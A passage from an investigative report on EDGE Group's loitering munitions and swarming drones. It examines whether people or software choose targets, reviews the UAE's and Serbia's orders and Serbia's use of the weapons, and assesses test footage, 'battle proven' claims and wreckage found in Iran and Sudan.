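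### "A decision is made among the swarm"

Halcon's chief executive, Saeed Al Mansoori, seemed to describe a much smaller human role when the company presented a swarming version of the Hunter 2 in February 2022. According to Breaking Defense's *Swarming drones in Abu Dhabi* (2022), he said that once the target is identified, "a decision is made among the swarm". He said the drones use the target's size, shape and category to decide how many of them are needed, "like two or four or five", and then start to dive.

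Al Mansoori's description doesn't necessarily conflict with EDGE's later wording. The decision he described is how many drones attack, not which target they attack. A remote pilot could designate a lorry and activate the attack, and the swarm could then assign two drones to it. The accounts would conflict if the drones identified the lorry and dived on it without a person's permission, and his description has no step in which a person gives permission. He may have left that step out because he was promoting the swarm, or the 2022 design may not have had it.

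Even if a person chose the target, letting software decide how many drones to send would still matter. Each Hunter 2-S carries up to 2 kg, so sending five instead of two would raise the maximum total payload from 4 kg to 10 kg. A pilot who approved the attack without knowing how many drones would be sent would not have judged its likely effect on people nearby.

Bode and Watts, citing earlier research, note that many advertised swarms are "either remote controlled or preprogramed", so Al Mansoori may have been describing an ambition or a set of fixed rules. He was talking about the Hunter 2, and EDGE has not advertised swarming for the Shadow 25, Shadow 50, RW-24 or QX drones.

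### Independent researchers have not filled the gap

Bode and Watts's report comes with a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023). It includes the Israeli Harpy, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the American Switchblade 300, but no EDGE weapons, although all those discussed here were already on the market or on display by then. The catalogue covers only a selection of the world's loitering munitions, so the omission is not evidence of how autonomous EDGE's products are.

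The catalogue's entry for the Harpy has a separate heading for human control over targeting. According to the report, the operator of a related weapon, the Harop, chooses the area where it loiters, can redirect it in flight, selects the target on video and can abort the attack. EDGE's sales material for the Shadow 25 and 50 has no information to put under the same heading, so the entry would have to read "No Data Available", the catalogue's label for missing information.

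Bode and Watts found that makers advertise most loitering munitions as having a human in the loop, so EDGE's silence on the Shadows is unusual. This may be because the Shadows seem to be, in effect, slow cruise missiles, and a company has less reason to mention a pilot for those than for a weapon that searches for targets. Watts and Bode caution that they can't know the rules under which armed forces use the weapons, even when makers promise human control. They want governments to publish more about operators' control and training.

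### EDGE and the UAE on human control

EDGE's executives have spoken more often about autonomy than about its limits. In January 2024 Ahmed Al Khoori, the group's senior vice president for strategy and excellence, described a future user who would have a system "that can decide for the end user". *AI has changed defence industry expectations, says Edge executive* (Combs, 2024) also quotes him as saying that autonomous systems must carry out their missions "in an ethical form", with better algorithms to reduce collateral damage. He was talking about the industry in general and, as reported, didn't say that a person should approve each attack.

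Al Khoori gave a similar answer in *Exporting unmanned technologies to the world*, an interview with the military magazine Al Jundi after that year's UMEX fair. He said AI could give users more power and reduce the danger to human life, but again did not mention human control of attacks.

A clearer statement came from Condor, a Brazilian maker of non-lethal weapons in which EDGE bought a 51% stake in 2024. Its international sales manager, Renan Annize, told Aletihad (2025) that equipment using AI should keep a function that lets humans regain control. He was discussing crowd-control products, so his remark can't be taken as EDGE's policy on loitering munitions.

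The UAE's position on autonomous weapons matters because its armed forces are Halcon's main customer, as Al Mansoori told Breaking Defense. In December 2023 the UAE was one of 11 states that abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). A year later it voted for another, while Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained, according to the voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Such resolutions aren't binding, so the second vote shows diplomatic support for the UN's work but doesn't commit the UAE to any particular form of human control.

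The UAE has also left autonomous weapons out of broader statements on disarmament. In autumn 2025 the UAE Mission to the UN (2025) discussed nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, and in an earlier statement, apparently from 2023, it discussed both of these and cyberattacks. In both statements the UAE endorsed those of the Arab Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, so it may have supported a position on autonomous weapons through them.

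International rules may eventually require more. A draft text before UN experts in September 2026 combined prohibitions with regulations and emphasised the role of humans in the use of force, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that talks in November ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, after Russian opposition weakened the agreement.

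## Orders, production, tests and reported use

Serbia has acquired both Shadow models, and its defence ministry describes them as weapons for stationary targets. This is the only account from a user, and it fits the simplest reading of EDGE's sales material, in which a person enters coordinates and the Shadow flies to them. There is less evidence about the other weapons, and none of it shows software choosing a target.

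### The UAE's order for Shadows

EDGE (2023) announced at the IDEX arms fair on 21 February 2023 that ADASI had signed a contract worth 1.33 billion dirhams (about $360 million) to supply the Shadow 25 and Shadow 50 to the UAE's armed forces. According to *IDEX 2023* (Binnie, 2023), it was one of several munitions contracts, together worth 9.27 billion dirhams, that EDGE companies won in the first two days of the fair. More than half of that total was for the Desert Sting 25, a small guided bomb.

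The announcement gives no quantities or delivery dates. The money would buy 1,000 aircraft at $360,000 each or 3,000 at $120,000, but it may also cover launchers, training and spare parts. The contract doesn't include the RW-24, and no order for any QX drone appears to have been announced.

EDGE repeated in the announcement that the Shadows strike "fixed targets". It claimed advanced AI for the Hunter contract at the same fair, but not for the Shadow contract. The UAE therefore seems to have bought the Shadows to attack places whose coordinates it already knows, although this inference relies on the seller's description.

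### Serbia and the RW-24

*Serbia orders loitering munitions from UAE* (Bozinovski, 2023) describes the RW-24 as a joint development by ADASI, Halcon and two Serbian companies, Teleoptik-Žiroskopi and Sloboda. It reports that the Serbian assistant defence minister, Nenad Miloradović, told a conference in Belgrade in May 2021 that Sloboda was working on warheads of 8 to 13 kg and Teleoptik-Žiroskopi was developing an imaging infrared seeker.

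Both jobs match the RW-24 variants EDGE had launched three months earlier, with payloads of up to 13 kg and a thermal seeker. EDGE said at the time that it designed and manufactured the weapons itself. If the Serbian seeker was meant for the RW-24 Seeker, EDGE launched that variant before the seeker, its most important part, was finished.

The word "imaging" also makes it less likely that the weapon simply steers towards the hottest point in view, because an imaging seeker produces a picture that lets software follow a vehicle's shape. Either a person or software could still make the first choice of target.

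Reports of Serbia's later purchase differ. Gosselin-Malo (2023), in *Serbia, UAE cozy up over tiny drone bombers* for Defense News, reported that President Aleksandar Vučić announced at IDEX in February 2023 that Serbia would buy loitering munitions from the UAE. Bozinovski instead reported for Janes that Vučić said Serbia was negotiating, without identifying the product. On 22 February, Nemanja Starovic, a state secretary at the defence ministry, said that Serbia had ordered "a very serious quantity", according to Beta Briefing's *Defense Secretary*.

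The only source to connect the order with the RW-24 was *Večernje Novosti*, a Belgrade daily close to the government. On 25 February it reported that the two sides had finalised the deal and that it "likely" covered the RW-24, according to Bozinovski's summary. The paper said that delivery could take six months and that Serbia might produce some components. Bozinovski found no official announcement that the deal had been finalised.

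### What Serbia received

The EDGE weapons that later appeared in Serbia were called the SM1 and SM2. Serbian forces used both UAE-built munitions at an exercise on 4 July 2024, according to Bozinovski in *Serbian exercise demonstrates UAE-supplied and indigenously developed loitering munitions*. The larger SM2 flew outside the exercise area, while an SM1 hit a ground target with a simulated explosion.

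The SM2 is a different munition from the RW-24. It has a maximum take-off weight of 70 kg and carries up to 23 kg, according to Army Recognition's *New SM-2 loitering munition expands Serbian Army’s reach with 250 km range*, while the original RW-24 weighs less than 45 kg and carries 8 kg. The SM1 could be an RW-24 under a new name, but Serbia has published too little about it to tell. Miloradović said only that the SM1's range was far greater than the Osica's, a Serbian munition that reaches 20 km.

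Deliveries seem to have continued. In an interview published in the defence ministry's magazine in September 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Ivan Ristić of Serbia's Mixed Artillery Brigade said that the brigade had received SM-2M aircraft after training in the UAE (Švedić (2026), *Мобилна ватрена моћ на бојишту*).

Defence Blog's *Serbia showcases UAE-made kamikaze drones* reports that Serbia displayed both Shadow models at rehearsals for a military parade in Belgrade in September 2025, their first known public appearance in Europe. The Serbian Ministry of Defence's *Sub-Echelon of UAV/UGV Systems* lists them with the SM-1 and SM-2 among the equipment of its drone units. The 2023 deal may have covered these four weapons, in which case the newspaper's guess about the RW-24 was wrong.

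As of December 2026, no confirmation had surfaced that Serbia had received or produced anything called an RW-24. EDGE took both Shadows to a Belgrade arms fair in September 2025, but its press release, carried by Zawya (2025), doesn't mention the RW-24. Serbia had once presented the RW-24 alongside a local munition called the Gavran. In June 2026 Vučić said the Gavran would enter full-scale production. The Serbian Ministry of Defence's *Display of Modernised and Newly Introduced Serbian Armed Forces Equipment and Systems* (2026) doesn't include the RW-24.

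### How Serbia describes targeting

According to the Serbian Ministry of Defence, both Shadows are for "static, unprotected targets (personnel and equipment) in open areas", at ranges of up to 250 km for the Shadow 25 and 300 km for the Shadow 50. The ministry may have taken the word "static" from EDGE, but as a buyer it had no obvious reason to repeat it if the weapons could also pursue moving vehicles.

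"Personnel" fits less well, because people in the open rarely stay in one place for long. At 167 km/h, a Shadow 50 takes about 1 hour and 48 minutes to fly 300 km, and the last 200 km are beyond the 100 km range that ADASI advertises for its data link. Soldiers standing beside their trucks at launch could leave before it arrives. The description makes more sense for a camp, where someone is likely to be present at any hour, although not always the intended targets.

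The ministry gives more detail about the SM-2, which uses satellite navigation. Operators plan the mission from workstations in a vehicle. One workstation receives target data from the battalion commander or a higher command, so a person gives the crew the target before launch. Serbia may use the Shadows in the same way, but the ministry doesn't describe a control station for them.

Army Recognition adds that the SM-2 can hold over an area "while operators make engagement decisions". The ministry does not mention a camera on the SM-2, and without one, operators would have little new information to base those decisions on.

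Miloradović's comments on the SM1 suggest why such a weapon might not need a camera. He said that the real warhead would have been far more destructive to people and vehicles in an area of 100 by 50 m. With an area that large, a navigation error of a few metres would matter little in an attack on a group of parked lorries, but the warhead would also endanger any bystanders near them.

### Production and the launch canister

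EDGE was assembling the Shadow 50 in August 2026. A photograph with the AFP article *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (Iskandarani, 2026) shows employees at the drone's assembly unit in Abu Dhabi. The photograph is better evidence of production than a brochure, but the article gives no output figures and its text doesn't discuss the Shadow 50.

The same article reports that EPI, an EDGE company that makes precision parts, is adding a 5,600-square-metre plant to make very small jet engines for autonomous vehicles. The Shadow 25 has a jet engine, so it may be one of these vehicles, although EPI's chief executive did not name it.

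EDGE's 2026 marketing for the Shadow 25 focuses on the canister, which is used to store, transport and launch the munition. The crew can fire from a truck or trailer in a confined space, without a runway or fixed launch site, then drive away before the enemy shoots back. Chomsky reports that EDGE promotes the system for such "shoot-and-scoot" operations.

A crew that leaves immediately after launch fits better with a target chosen beforehand than with an operator who watches the whole flight. At 400 km/h, the Shadow 25 would take 15 minutes to reach the edge of its data link's range. But EDGE could put the control station in a second vehicle some distance away, so the canister alone doesn't show who controls the attack.

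The RW-24 is the only one of these weapons with documented shared design work. EDGE credits ADASI with developing the Shadow 25, and there is no published evidence that the Shadow models or the QX drones are based on a foreign design. Defence Blog says observers have compared the Shadow 50 to Iran's Shahed-136, a larger propeller-driven attack drone. The two have similar roles, but that is not evidence that one derives from the other.

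### Tests

On 19 March 2025 EDGE released a video of the Shadow 3, the smaller weapon that it also sells for shooting down drones. According to Binnie in *Edge reveals Shadow 3 UAV test*, the video mixes computer-generated scenes with footage of a real aircraft flying and hitting two stacked shipping containers. It doesn't show the real aircraft taking off, which the Shadow 3 has to do vertically on electric propellers before changing to forward flight. EDGE used animation to show the rear wings folding into position after launch.

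The real footage shows that a Shadow 3 could fly into a large stationary object. An operator could have steered it there by video, a seeker could have followed the containers after someone marked them, or the aircraft could have flown to their coordinates. All three would look the same from outside. To support EDGE's claim of "autonomous target acquisition", a test would have to include objects that the weapon should ignore, and the weapon would have to find the right one without anyone marking it.

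EDGE has also published footage of the larger models. The munitions researcher Trevor Ball cites a company video from January 2024, *Shadow 50 Testing*. In September 2026 EDGE supplied a still captioned "SHADOW 25 Canister Launch" for an interview with its chief executive, *Inside UAE’s February 28 defence response as EDGE systems deployed* (Dayanand, 2026). The still shows a launch, so it is not evidence of how the weapon finds a target 250 km away.

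Journalists from the magazine Monocle saw Shadows fly when they visited EDGE's test range in 2026. *Edge Group, the defence conglomerate driving the UAE’s fast-growing arms industry* describes aircraft launching in quick succession, climbing sharply and turning out over the water towards their targets. It doesn't specify which version of the Shadow flew, whether the aircraft hit anything or what the operators were doing.

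### The "battle proven" claim

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles at the UAE. Six months later Khaled Al Zaabi, president of EDGE's platforms and systems cluster, told AFP that only "a handful" of the group's products had been battle proven before the war. He said that "a lot of products" were battle proven now and called this "the absolute selling point".

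Al Zaabi did not name a Shadow, the RW-24 or a QX drone in the remarks that Iskandarani quotes. The photograph of the Shadow 50 line comes from the same article, but AFP doesn't report that the Shadow 50 had been used in combat.

Other executives went further, telling Monocle that the armed forces had used the Shadow fleet "extensively" to help intercept Iranian projectiles. This is hard to believe of the two larger models, which EDGE sells for fixed targets. The Shadow 25 is fast enough to catch a propeller-driven drone, but EDGE does not advertise a seeker that could find one. If the claim is true, it most likely refers to the Shadow 3.

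In May 2026, a reporter asked EDGE's chief executive, Hamad Al Marar, which of the group's systems had defended the UAE. In Breaking Defense's *EDGE CEO talks company's role in Iran conflict, plus future partnerships* (2026), he names SKYSHIELD and NAVCONTROL, which jam or deceive drones' radio and satellite navigation. He then refers to "the rest" of the UAE's inventory, which could include the Shadow but doesn't confirm its use.

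EDGE's chairman has said that locally made jammers accounted for 85% of drone interceptions, according to AFP. If so, all other defences, including American missiles, accounted for the remaining 15%, and the word "extensively" looks like an exaggeration. Albert Vidal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank, told AFP that such figures were hard to verify and that EDGE's air defence products were still in development when the war began.

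Even a confirmed interception would not show who had selected the drone as a target. "Battle proven" could simply mean that an engine started and a warhead exploded when it should have.

### Wreckage in Iran, Sudan and Yemen

As of December 2026, no known report by UN investigators, wreckage analysts or a major news agency had identified a Shadow 25, Shadow 50, RW-24 or QX drone in combat. The closest evidence concerns three other aircraft. In *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan*, Ball attributes them to EDGE and its subsidiaries with moderate to high confidence.

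One of the three munitions appeared in Iran. Iranian media published pictures of its engine on 20 March 2026 and of whole wrecks on 29 March. The munition carried a Modamer, a 34.5 kg fragmentation warhead made by Halcon, and had a two-cylinder piston engine similar to the Shadow 50-P's.

Those two parts rule out most of the weapons EDGE advertises. The warhead is too heavy for the RW-24, the QX drones and the Shadow 25, which also has a jet engine. A Shadow 50 could lift it, but Ball had pictures of the Shadow 50-P for comparison and still treats the wrecks as a separate, unidentified model. A similar engine may mean only that EDGE buys engines for several aircraft from the same supplier.

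Ball's finding conflicts with the headline of Intelligence Online's *Les Émirats frappent l'Iran, mais l'industrie nationale est aux abonnés absents* (2026), which describes the UAE's own arms industry as absent from its strikes on Iran. The article's introduction reports only that the UAE used foreign equipment first, so Emirati drones could have followed. Photographs of a Halcon warhead in the wreckage are stronger evidence than the headline.

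The Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, have used the other two models in Sudan. A wreck of one of them, or of an early variant, appeared in Yemen in 2022. Al Marar told Monocle that EDGE had "never supplied Sudan", and the UAE denies backing the Rapid Support Forces. Neither model is known to be a Shadow, RW-24 or QX, so the dispute over Sudan doesn't show where those three weapons have gone.

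Ball's analysis of wreckage covers engines, warheads, fuses and control-surface parts, which help trace a manufacturer, but it doesn't describe any guidance electronics. A camera or image processor, if one survived a crash, could reveal more about autonomy than any brochure.
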